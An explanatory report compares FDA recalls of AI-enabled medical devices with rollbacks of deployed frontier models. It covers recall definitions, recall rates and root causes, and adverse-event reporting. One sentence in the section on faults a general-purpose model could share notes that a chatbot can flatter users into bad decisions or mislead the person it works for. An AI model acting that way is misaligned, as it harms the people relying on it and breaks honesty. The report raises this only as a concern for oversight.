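# What recalls of AI medical devices teach about rolling back deployed frontier models

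## What counts as recalling a device and as rolling back a model

A recall is a firm's correction or removal of a marketed product that violates the law. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls of medical devices, a growing number of which contain artificial intelligence. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem when a deployed model turns out to be faulty. One remedy is a rollback, which replaces the model with an earlier version. Comparing recalls with rollbacks requires defining the terms first, because device firms work under written definitions and leave public records of their actions, while model developers mostly choose their own terms and decide what to publish.

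### AI-enabled medical devices and 510(k) clearance

An AI-enabled medical device contains or consists of AI software, which may run on a hospital computer, on a cloud server, or inside a machine such as a scanner. Two products from autumn 2026 are fairly ordinary examples. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a program that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026) lists software that estimates from a CT scan how far a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that image analysis of this sort was the most common use of AI.

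The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, starting with one from 1995. The list had about 1,450 entries in June 2026, according to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Later that year, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the total had passed 1,500. Neither figure is a full count. The FDA warns that it finds entries mainly by searching authorisation documents for AI-related terms, so it can miss devices described in other words. Much health software also falls outside the legal definition of a device, including administrative tools, wellness apps and some programs that advise clinicians.

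Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. It does not have to prove from scratch that the product is safe and effective. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must develop clinical evidence. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can go through de novo classification.

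The file on UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, illustrates what a 510(k) involves. UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin under a plan set by their clinician. Its predicate was an older insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. In the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the entry under clinical studies is "Not applicable". The company submitted a risk analysis, evidence of software testing, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could operate the app safely. According to *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, Stanford researchers had earlier run a randomised trial of a related voice-based system, but the FDA's summary does not rely on it. The review took just under three months.

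Critics think this is too little. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, says 96 percent of AI-enabled devices came through 510(k), and calls the route "specifically designed to eliminate requirements for safety and efficacy testing". That is an overstatement, since UpDoc's file contains a good deal of testing. Kim is more convincing in arguing that a machine-learned model is a statistical object, whose likeness to an older product is weak evidence of how it will behave in a clinic. When the evidence before sale is weak, more faults will come to light only in use, and the recall system has to deal with them.

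### What the FDA means by a recall

Legally, a recall is a firm's correction or removal of a marketed product that, in the FDA's view, breaks the law badly enough to justify legal action such as seizure. This definition is in section 7.3 of eCFR's *Title 21*, the government's online edition of the food and drug regulations. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) explains that firms nearly always act voluntarily. In rare cases, the FDA can order a recall.

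Correction covers repair, modification, adjustment, relabelling, inspection and even destruction of the product, as long as nobody physically moves it to another location. Monitoring patients also counts. Removal means taking the product away. A "recalled" device therefore often stays in use. Suppose the chest X-ray program missed nodules in images from one brand of scanner. The manufacturer might send hospitals a new warning for the instructions while its engineers worked on a patch, and then send the patch. Both steps would be corrections, and radiologists could keep using the program throughout.

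Physical location is a better test for infusion pumps than for software. A hospital that deletes a faulty program in effect destroys it on site, so on a literal reading the deletion is a correction. Whether a software recall is classed as a correction or a removal is therefore a poor guide to whether the product went out of service.

The FDA also gives each recall a class, according to the health hazard:

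- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
- Class III: the product is not likely to cause harm.

Class II recalls cover both likely but temporary injuries and unlikely but serious ones. The numbering can confuse newcomers because the FDA also sorts devices into Classes I to III by risk, but in the opposite order, with Class III the highest. A Class II device can be the subject of a Class I recall.

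Market withdrawals and stock recoveries do not count as recalls. In a market withdrawal, a firm removes or corrects a product over a minor violation that would not lead to legal action, or over no violation, as in routine stock rotation. In a stock recovery, the firm removes or corrects a product that it has not marketed or that has not left its direct control. The difference between a recall and a market withdrawal is legal, so a firm can remove every unit of a product from every hospital without recalling it in the FDA's sense. It can also recall a product by changing its label.

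### How a developer serves a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights. A hosted model instead stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers use it over the internet.

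A question typed into a chatbot passes through several layers before an answer comes back. The service adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions on tone, forbidden topics, available tools and the like, which the user usually does not see. Safety filters, often smaller models trained for the purpose, can check both the question and the answer and block either. Many services also have a router, which picks the model or version to handle the request, for example a cheap one for easy questions and a slower one for hard questions. The chosen model's weights then generate the answer.

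Ordinary use does not alter a model's weights, which change when the developer trains and installs new ones. A snapshot is a fixed, named version of a model that the developer can serve again later. Business customers can often request a particular snapshot by name, while users of a chat app generally get whichever version the developer has chosen.

What people call "the model" is therefore made up of several parts, any of which can be faulty, and the remedy depends on which one is. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without any training, but new weights need training and then testing. A bad answer on a user's screen does not show which part produced it.

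### What a developer can do about a faulty model

Suppose a developer installs an update on Monday, and by Wednesday users have noticed that the model invents drug doses. The developer could return to the previous week's version, which is a rollback. It could leave the new version running but block questions about doses or switch the model off for one group of users, either of which is a restriction. It could take the faulty model out of service, which is a withdrawal whether or not another version replaces it. Or it could keep the faulty version in service until a corrected update is ready, which is a forward fix.

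Planned retirement happens for a different reason. The developer takes an old model out of service on a schedule, usually because newer models are better or because it costs too much to run, and the model need not have a fault.

These categories overlap. Going back to last week's weights is both a rollback and a withdrawal, because it removes this week's weights from use, but going back to last week's system prompt withdraws no model. A developer in a hurry may also restrict a model on the first day and release a forward fix two weeks later. Any account of a case needs to include which part changed and what users had in the meantime.

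The table sets the two vocabularies side by side.

| Device term | Nearest model term | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Rollback, restriction or forward fix | A new warning label can be a correction even if the product itself stays the same |
| Removal | Withdrawal | Removal means moving a product; a developer stops serving a hosted model from its own servers |
| Market withdrawal | Planned retirement | A market withdrawal can still involve a minor violation |
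| Stock recovery | Cancelling a release before launch | A hosted model stays under the developer's control even after launch |
| Recall class | No common scale | Each developer judges severity in its own way |

The word "withdrawal" causes the most confusion. The FDA uses "market withdrawal" for mild cases that involve little or no legal fault. Here, withdrawing a model is a response to a problem and may be the most drastic step the developer can take.

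Stock recovery only partly fits hosted models. The FDA's description requires that the product has not left premises under the firm's control and that the firm has released no part of the lot for sale or use. A hosted model meets the first condition, but one with millions of users fails the second. Its developer can still reach the faulty product, as in stock recovery, but customers have already had the exposure that a recall is meant to address. If the weights have been published, other people already hold copies that the developer can't reach.

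### Whether the FDA has authorised generative AI

Few authorised devices resemble a frontier model, and whether any do depends partly on how terms are defined. Over 100 of the devices in the review by Singh and colleagues use AI to generate data, but none involved a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots. The FDA reserves the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products whose generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality". In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no authorised device of this kind. The spokesperson who gave MedTech Dive the figure of 1,500 said the same, after the FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August.

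According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, UpDoc announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what the company described as the first medical software with patient-facing large language models. McGuireWoods ties the announcement to the December 2025 clearance, but Innolitics said the company might mean a newer clearance not yet in the public database. The FDA's decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but identifies no language model. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, describes a split design in which the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

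That split may explain the disagreement. If the FDA regards the dosing algorithm as the device's real function, it could treat the conversation as an accessory and leave UpDoc out of its count. This is a guess, and a patient who talks to the app might reasonably disagree about which function is the real one.

Other generative products were at an earlier stage of the regulatory process. In late November 2026, Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received a breakthrough designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology Reporting*, 2026). The designation is meant to speed up development and review, but it does not permit sale. The rules were also unsettled. The FDA took comments on its discussion paper until 19 October, and its page on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled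 Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance. In November, Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments and had yet to write the policy.

At the start of December 2026, the FDA appears to have acknowledged no authorised generative device, with UpDoc as a disputed exception. Almost all recalls of AI devices up to then involved software with narrow outputs, such as a mark on an image or a measurement.

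### Where devices and models differ from the start

A device has a declared intended use. UpDoc's is medication management for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the FDA's summary adds that people with type 1 diabetes should not use it. An investigator can compare a complaint with that statement to judge whether the product did what it was meant to do. A general-purpose model has no comparable statement. Developers publish usage policies, but these mostly list prohibited uses and are little help in deciding whether a clumsy legal brief or poor medical advice counts as a fault.

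The FDA also authorises a device before sale, which puts a description of the product on file. Later changes generally need a new submission, unless they fall within a predetermined change control plan, a list of future modifications that the FDA has accepted in advance. UpDoc's plan allows six categories of change, including new languages and new ways to enter glucose readings. Every change must pass all the software tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Developers of frontier models have generally released new versions on their own judgement. Device regulation may be moving closer to that practice. An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets some companies, including one with an AI voice agent for cognitive behavioural therapy, collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty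 before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Finally, a device recall goes into a public register. Researchers can download the entries, each with a stated root cause, from openFDA, the FDA's open data service. Chen and colleagues used these entries to study 162 recalls. Because the register has no code for AI, they had to match entries against the FDA's incomplete list of AI-enabled devices, so their count omits recalls of AI devices missing from that list. Model developers have no equivalent register. Outsiders learn of a rollback from the company's own post, from journalists or from users who notice that the answers have changed. If a developer edits a system prompt without announcing it, there may be no public trace of the fault or the repair.

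## How many AI devices have been recalled, and for what faults

By late 2024, device firms had recalled about one in twenty of the AI-enabled medical devices on the FDA's list. Estimates of the share of these recalls due to software problems range from half to three-quarters, but few recall entries describe an error by a machine-learned model. That limits the lessons for frontier models, since a chatbot developer can learn little from hardware faults such as a cracked probe handle.

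### Recall rates and recall counts

Three research groups matched the FDA's list against its recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls for 60 of 950 devices, or 6.3 percent. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which uses an earlier version of the list, reports recalls for 40 of 691, or 5.8 percent. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports recalls for 43 of 903, or 4.8 percent, and reuses device data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025).

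These rates are close, and the differences probably come more from the dates and device lists the studies used than from the devices themselves. Ren and colleagues stopped at the end of August 2024, while the other two groups searched the recall database that November. The length of the FDA's list is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues put it at 950 devices on 7 August 2024, but Windecker and colleagues counted 903 at the end of that month.

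The number of recalls varies more, because each group had its own idea of what to count.

| Study | Devices examined | Devices recalled | Recalls | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 | 182 | Each pairing of a recall number with a device |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 | 113 | Recalls linked to a device's authorisation number |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 | Recall entries in openFDA, by root cause |
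| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 | Not given | Devices with a recall, and the time until it |

Counting every pairing of a recall number with a device raises the total. The FDA can issue several recall numbers for a single problem, such as one for each affected model, and one number can cover several devices. Lee and colleagues plot distinct recall numbers and distinct underlying events separately, but use the pairings for their main results.

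A single recall decision can produce several FDA entries, as one by Siemens did. On 19 December 2025, Siemens Medical Solutions began removing three brain-imaging applications from certain CT scanners because the applications lacked 510(k) clearance. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-1242-2026* (2026), a copy of one of the FDA's entries, lists the recall as voluntary and Class II. The same action has at least three more entries, one per scanner model. RegDataLab's *Z-1240-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026) covers 88 units of the NAEOTOM Alpha, and RegDataLab's *Z-1239-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2026) covers two units of the SOMATOM X.ceed. Areazine's *Siemens Medical Solutions Recalls NAEOTOM Alpha.Prime Software Applications* lists five units of a third model, and Areazine's *Siemens Medical Solutions Recalls NAEOTOM Alpha.Pro Software Applications* lists two of a fourth.

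This case is one recall if we count decisions and four if we count recall numbers. The method of Lee and colleagues would give twelve if the FDA's list had a separate entry for each of the three applications. Recording one decision under several recall numbers is not unusual for Siemens or the FDA. When a version of Siemens' syngo.CT software was found to interrupt scans, which meant some patients might need a second scan, the FDA gave the same reason, word for word, in more than one entry.

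The Siemens removal also shows that a recall need not involve a malfunction. One of the three applications calculates ASPECTS, a score of early stroke damage on a CT scan, so a wrong result could be serious. But the stated reason for the recall is purely legal, and nothing in the entries suggests that anyone had found a wrong result. Studies that start from the list of authorised devices will tend to miss recalls like this. Chen and colleagues found no AI recalls under the FDA's code for a missing marketing application, compared with 101 among other 510(k) devices.

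Six of the 40 recalled devices in the study by Lin and colleagues account for 67 of the 113 recalls, while 25 had just one each. One device had 27 recalls, for faults that included underestimating a patient's radiation dose. A breakdown of recalls by cause therefore mostly reflects faults in a few complicated machines.

A recall rate of 5 or 6 percent is lower than the baseline in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, by Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026). They found that firms had recalled 11.1 percent of the 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023. Lin and colleagues also describe the rate for AI devices as lower than for other devices. But half the devices in the baseline had been on the market for 9.6 years or more, and many AI devices are only a few years old. Lee and colleagues allowed for age with a survival analysis, which estimates the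 share of devices still free of recalls at each point after clearance. They estimated that 8.2 percent of AI devices have a recall within five years. Dhawan and colleagues had no recall dates for most of their baseline and could not produce a matching five-year figure, so the claim that AI devices have fewer recalls is unproven.

All of these figures are also getting old. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, reports about 1,600 authorised devices in September 2026, some 650 more than the largest recall study covers. Recall studies also cannot count faults that a manufacturer fixes in a routine software update without reporting a correction, a limitation that Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

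### What the records give as the cause

Lee and colleagues sorted their 182 recalls by what went wrong for the user. They counted 109 diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 delays or losses of function, 14 physical hazards, and 13 biochemical hazards. The remaining two presumably belong to a fifth category, postmarket changes, for which the paper gives no number.

Chen and colleagues looked at why the fault arose, using the FDA's root-cause codes. Manufacturers do the investigating, and the FDA checks whether their reasoning makes sense. Software design was the cause in 68 of 162 recalls, or 42 percent, compared with 7 percent for other 510(k) devices. Device design added 13. Together the two design codes cover 81 recalls, exactly half. (One table in the paper prints 91 beside the correct percentage, which looks like a slip.)

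In another 37 recalls, or 23 percent, the cause was still "under investigation by firm", compared with 9 percent for other 510(k) devices. Part of the difference may be due to age, since newer recalls are more likely to be unresolved and the FDA can revise a cause until it closes the recall. Without these 37, software design accounts for 54 percent of the recalls. In the unresolved cases, firms recalled devices before they could explain the fault.

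Changes to a product or process, the category closest to a bad model update, caused 11 recalls, or 7 percent. Chen and colleagues point out that this share is higher than the 5 percent for other devices, but the difference comes to only about three recalls. The categories also overlap, so a programmer's mistake in an update could reasonably be recorded as a software design fault instead of a change.

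One entry under "software change control" concerns a Siemens system that helps staff mark a patient's position before radiotherapy. According to the FDA, after an upgrade the software automatically changed the laser settings and could show staff the wrong coordinates. The product may not be on the AI list, but this is a familiar problem with software updates. The new version worked as built but changed a setting that nobody had meant to change.

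Misuse may well accompany other problems, but it is rarely the official reason for a recall. Chen and colleagues found "use error" as the root cause in only 2 of 162 recall entries. Ren and colleagues write in their summary that "use-related deviations most often triggered recalls", meaning that people had used devices in ways the manufacturer did not expect. Their evidence, problem codes from reports to the FDA and European safety notices, does not support this well. Twelve of the recalled devices had a usage code, eleven had a software code and ten had a code for faulty output, but a device can have several codes, and a usage complaint need not be the reason the firm recalled it.

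### Hardware faults, software faults and model errors

Recall rates differed most between products that combine software with a physical device and standalone software. Ren and colleagues found that firms had recalled 29 of 239 combined products (12.1 percent) and 14 of 664 standalone software products (2.1 percent). After adjustment for other features of the devices, the recall rate for combined products was still about 4.5 times as high. Firms had recalled 2 of the 6 implants on the list and 3 of the 17 haematology devices, many of which depend on chemical reagents.

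Many recalls of AI devices are for equipment faults that would have been the same without the AI. Lin and colleagues give an example for each of their 40 recalled devices, and those unrelated to AI include weak batteries, a locking mechanism that prevented scanning, and an MRI scanner loud enough to damage hearing. Lubricating grease that left dots or lines on head scans appears twice, once for each of two affected devices.

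Lin and colleagues attribute 85 of the 113 recalls, about three-quarters, to software. Most of their software examples are ordinary programming faults. One program could flip an image left to right, one logged the same blood glucose reading twice, and another could bring up a different patient when a clinician compared scans. These errors are dangerous, but a program with no machine learning could make all of them. Only one of the 40 examples, a program with low sensitivity, clearly looks like a failure of the model itself. It missed too many of the cases it was supposed to find. One or two others, such as "incorrect measurements", are described too briefly to classify.

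In 2021, Caption Health recalled software that analyses ultrasound videos of the heart and estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that a chamber of the heart pumps out with each beat. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Caption Interpretation Auto Ejection Fraction Software* (2021), version 1.2.0 could include unintended video frames, which could make the estimate wrong. The recall covered 15 systems in five US states. Caption Health phoned its customers on 19 May 2021, emailed them the next day, and asked them to check every ejection fraction against their own clinical judgement until their system was updated.

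The FDA classified this as a Class II recall. In model deployment it would be called a forward fix, because the faulty version stayed in service, with a warning, while customers waited for a new one. Since a device can be recalled and still in use, it is odd that Windecker and colleagues divide their 903 devices into those "available for clinical use" and those recalled.

The FDA recorded the cause as "software design", a label that could cover either a neural network that misread good frames or ordinary code that passed bad frames to the network. The firm's explanation suggests that the ordinary code was at fault. Either way, the clinician saw a wrong number on the screen. The fault could also distort the software's image quality score, so a clinician could not safely use a high score to decide which estimates to trust.

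Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the public databases lack detail on software-specific faults and on how a model's performance drifts in real use. The databases have no category that separates errors in a trained model from errors in the program around it, so the 42 percent of recalls attributed to "software design" can't be taken as the share caused by bad AI.

### Whether weak evidence before sale predicts recall

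Most AI devices have little evidence to support them. Lin and colleagues found that only 6 of 691 devices had data from a randomised trial in their FDA summaries. In radiology, the field with the most AI devices, 0.3 percent of cleared tools have registered trials, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Lee and colleagues report that the least-tested devices are the most likely to be recalled.

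The researchers read the FDA's summaries and sorted the devices into three groups: no reported clinical validation, validation on existing patient data, or a prospective trial, which collects new data from patients. They then estimated how validation related to the chance of any recall, adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Because recalls are uncommon, this is close to triple the risk.

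The unadjusted figures from Ren and colleagues are similar. Firms had recalled 7.8 percent of devices whose summaries said there was no clinical study, 2.6 percent of those with a study, and 7.2 percent of those whose summaries were unclear on the point.

Ren and colleagues then adjusted for other features, including whether the product had hardware, and most of the gap disappeared. After the adjustment, devices with missing study information had a hazard ratio of 1.39 relative to devices with a study, meaning their rate of recall was 39 percent higher. The 95 percent credible interval, the range of most plausible values under their model, runs from 0.84 to 3.52. That range includes 1, which would mean no difference.

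Ren and colleagues still count this as evidence of increased risk, because their threshold was an 80 percent probability that the ratio is above 1. This lenient standard allows up to a one-in-five chance that the effect is absent or runs the other way. Their example of a typical product is a North American radiology device that combines software and hardware and has no reported problems. Its predicted chance of recall within a year is 3.7 percent if it has a clinical study, 4.9 percent if it has none and 5.4 percent if the information is missing. The uncertainty around each figure is several times larger than the differences between them.

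Hardware is the most likely reason the two studies disagree. A scanner has far more parts that can fail than a standalone program, and its manufacturer may support a new AI feature with engineering tests instead of a study in patients. Such a product would have both weak clinical evidence and a high chance of recall, without the first causing the second. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware. They found an even stronger association with ownership. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch early. The association may also exist because the big scanner manufacturers are publicly traded, but they did not test this.

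Older research on medical devices in general also gives reason for caution. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall hazard of 510(k) devices. High-risk products go through premarket approval and can be expected to have more recalls, so the difference is not evidence that clinical trials make devices worse.

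A good clinical study might have exposed the program with low sensitivity, and perhaps Caption Health's stray frames. It would probably not have found the grease on the scanner, and it could easily have missed a bug that brings up the wrong patient once in a thousand comparisons. Many of the recorded faults call for better software testing, which a manufacturer can neglect even while running an excellent trial. A missing clinical study is a modest warning sign about a device. The recall data are too weak on their own to justify requiring such studies, so the case for requiring them has to rest mainly on the need to find out whether a device helps patients.

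### Which faults a general-purpose model could share

Only some of the recorded faults have close equivalents in a model that a developer serves over the internet. The device examples below come from the FDA's entries and from Lin and colleagues, and the right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent.

| Type of fault | Example from a device | Equivalent in a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
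| Wrong input | Unintended video frames in a heart measurement | The service cuts off half of a document before the model reads it |
| Mixed-up records | Another patient appears when a clinician compares scans | One user sees part of another user's conversation |
| Unintended change | An upgrade alters laser settings | An update alters the system prompt or the router |
| Delay or loss of function | A system fails to start promptly | An outage, or very slow answers |
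| Poor performance | A program misses too many cases | The model makes more errors in use than it did in tests |
| Missing authorisation | Brain applications without clearance | A release without an approval that law or company policy requires |
| Physical or biochemical hazard | A dangerously loud scanner or a faulty reagent | None, if the model only produces text |

The first four rows describe faults that can arise outside a model's weights. For example, if a fault in the upload code truncates documents, reinstalling last month's weights would not fix it. Restoring the whole configuration can fix a fault before anyone understands its cause, so it could be useful in cases like the 37 that Chen and colleagues found still under investigation. But it works only if a recent change introduced the fault, because a flaw present since launch will also be in the older version.

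The category of poor performance is harder to apply to frontier models than the table suggests, because a general-purpose model has no single intended use against which to measure its performance. An update may improve the model at most tasks and make it worse at a few, so one score wouldn't be enough to decide whether the update was faulty.

The device records also lack some of the faults that worry model developers most. A chatbot can flatter a user into a bad decision, help a criminal write malware, or mislead the person it is working for. The FDA has no root-cause code for such behaviour, and few of the devices on its list were capable of it. Lin and colleagues found that only 2 of 691 used generative AI, too few to analyse separately.

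## Who notices that an AI device is failing

A firm can recall a faulty device only after somebody has noticed the fault. That could be an engineer at the manufacturer, a radiologist who disagrees with a measurement, or a patient whose glucose app shows an impossible number. In the United States, the main public evidence about how faults are noticed comes from medical device reports, which the FDA publishes in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Each report tells the FDA of a death, serious injury or malfunction that may involve a device. For AI devices, the reports often leave out who noticed the problem, and they are a poor way to catch faults that are visible only in data from many patients.

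### Who must report, and how quickly

The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists separate duties for manufacturers, importers and "user facilities". The last group covers hospitals, nursing homes, surgical centres and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and reportable malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days |
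| Manufacturer | Events that need prompt action to protect public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Reportable malfunctions | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| User facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
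| User facility | Annual summary of its reports on deaths and serious injuries | FDA | 1 January, for the preceding year |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Manufacturers must report a malfunction only if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, so one that harmed nobody can still qualify. A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

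The time limit for reporting starts when an employee learns something that "reasonably suggests" a reportable event. The company does not have to prove that the device was at fault, and filing a report is not necessarily an admission that it was. But the company need not report an event if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a physician or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that the device did not contribute to the harm.

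Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays misses a collapsed lung, and the patient needs emergency surgery as a result. Once the medical staff realise what happened, the hospital has 10 working days to tell the manufacturer, but it need not tell the FDA until its next annual summary. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA, so the FDA may learn of the case about six weeks after the hospital does.

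If the radiologist spots the collapsed lung herself and ignores the program, the patient comes to no harm and the hospital has no duty to report the malfunction. The manufacturer might have to report it, but only if somebody tells the manufacturer. Hospitals therefore have to report fewer of a program's mistakes when clinicians are better at catching them.

Hospitals, doctors and patients can still report malfunctions voluntarily. Manufacturers must also keep a file of complaints, including any claim that a device is unreliable or performs badly, and check whether each one must be reported. FDA staff can inspect the records, but the public sees only the complaints that become reports. Since 2018, the FDA has let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of malfunctions instead of individual reports. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 552 of the 903 AI devices were eligible for this, so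 a count of reports can understate the number of incidents.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products account for 63 percent of the reports, a bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes from patients' samples and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app. Most of the reports on the bioMérieux machine describe it misidentifying a microbe, often apparently because its reference library was too limited.

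According to the paper, fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI. The paper's table, which sorts the reports by product code (the FDA's label for a type of device), contradicts the 98 percent figure. The four largest codes hold 776 of the 943 reports, or 82 percent, and four devices can't have more reports than the four largest codes. On these counts, reports on AI devices are no more concentrated than reports on other devices.

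Manufacturers and others classed 91 percent of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77 percent for devices without AI. They classed another 9 percent as injuries. The two reported deaths were both of people who used the Dario monitor, but the family said one death was unrelated to the device, and no evidence linked the other to it.

The reports are least informative about who noticed the problem and where. All 943 omit the location of the event. Babic and colleagues write that 73 percent omit whether the reporter was a health professional, though their counts (509 blank and 101 marked "No information") come to 65 percent. Either figure is well above the 43 percent for medical devices in general. The date of the event is missing from 32 percent and the reporter's occupation from 30 percent. Since most reports include an occupation, researchers could use the paper's public dataset to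 roughly count how many came from clinicians and how many from patients.

Some reports do contain enough detail to show how the problem was discovered. In January 2019, a hospital patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's heart analysis. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed that the result had been wrong. The company traced the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. Babic and colleagues think "injury" was the wrong category for this report because the device did not cause the error. That seems too strict, since the regulations explicitly include user error among the ways a device can contribute to an injury, and a false negative harms the patient just as much when a person made the mistake.

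The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. Many of the Dario reports classed as malfunctions resulted from user mistakes, such as testing with an expired strip. The WAVE Clinical Platform, a remote monitoring system, had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff, a failure that could kill someone. A manufacturer may also have more reports because it is conscientious about filing them.

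*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list. Only about 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One report, from June 2025, alleged that Sonio Detect, a prenatal ultrasound program, was labelling fetal structures as the wrong body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue.

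In at least 16 other reports, Medtronic's implantable heart monitors allegedly failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to "user confusion" or the way the data were displayed. Medtronic may well be right, but it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders have to trust the manufacturer to judge complaints about its own product.

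### Faults that do not show in a single patient

A medical device report describes something that happened to a particular patient or machine. That works for a cracked probe or a program that crashes, but much less well for a program whose answers are uncertain by design.

Suppose the chest X-ray program is labeled as finding 90 percent of collapsed lungs. It will then miss one in ten even when it works as intended, so a single miss does not prove a malfunction. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the program starts to miss one in four, each miss will look like the earlier ones. Only someone who counts the misses among confirmed cases will see the change.

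Babic and colleagues make the same point with probabilities. A device that gives a healthy patient an 80 percent chance of disease may be working properly, because that estimate leaves a one-in-five chance that the patient is healthy. But if it gives 80 percent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high, and a report on any one of those patients would not reveal the problem.

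Several well-known weaknesses of machine learning are of this kind. One is covariate shift, a change in the mix of patients, as when doctors use a program trained on obese younger men to assess older men who are not obese. Another is concept drift, a change in the relationship between patients' characteristics and the disease. A triage tool tested on general hospital patients might fail this way when a hospital uses it to manage the queue for intensive care. A program can also be biased, performing well on average but badly for one ethnic group, and the reporting form has no place for error rates by group. Under the regulations, trend analysis can trigger a five-day report, but only if the trend involves events that were themselves reportable.

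Busy doctors may stop looking at a program that is merely unhelpful. They have little reason to report the problem, and the manufacturer might not treat it as a malfunction if they did.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use. They also suggest that manufacturers check for unstable results by comparing similar patients, and they discuss labels, modelled on nutrition labels, that describe the people on whom a device was tested. These measures would help with changes the manufacturer knows about. But a hospital's patients can change without the manufacturer knowing, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. A label can only warn that drift might occur, so someone still has to compare the program's answers with what turned out to be true.

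The FDA has lost some of the people best placed to notice when an AI device is failing. Former employees told Reuters that the agency's scientists used to test devices' AI models and check whether performance deteriorated over time. Early in 2025, about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the main unit for this work left or lost their jobs. A government spokesperson said the agency was still applying the same rigorous standards and still recruiting.

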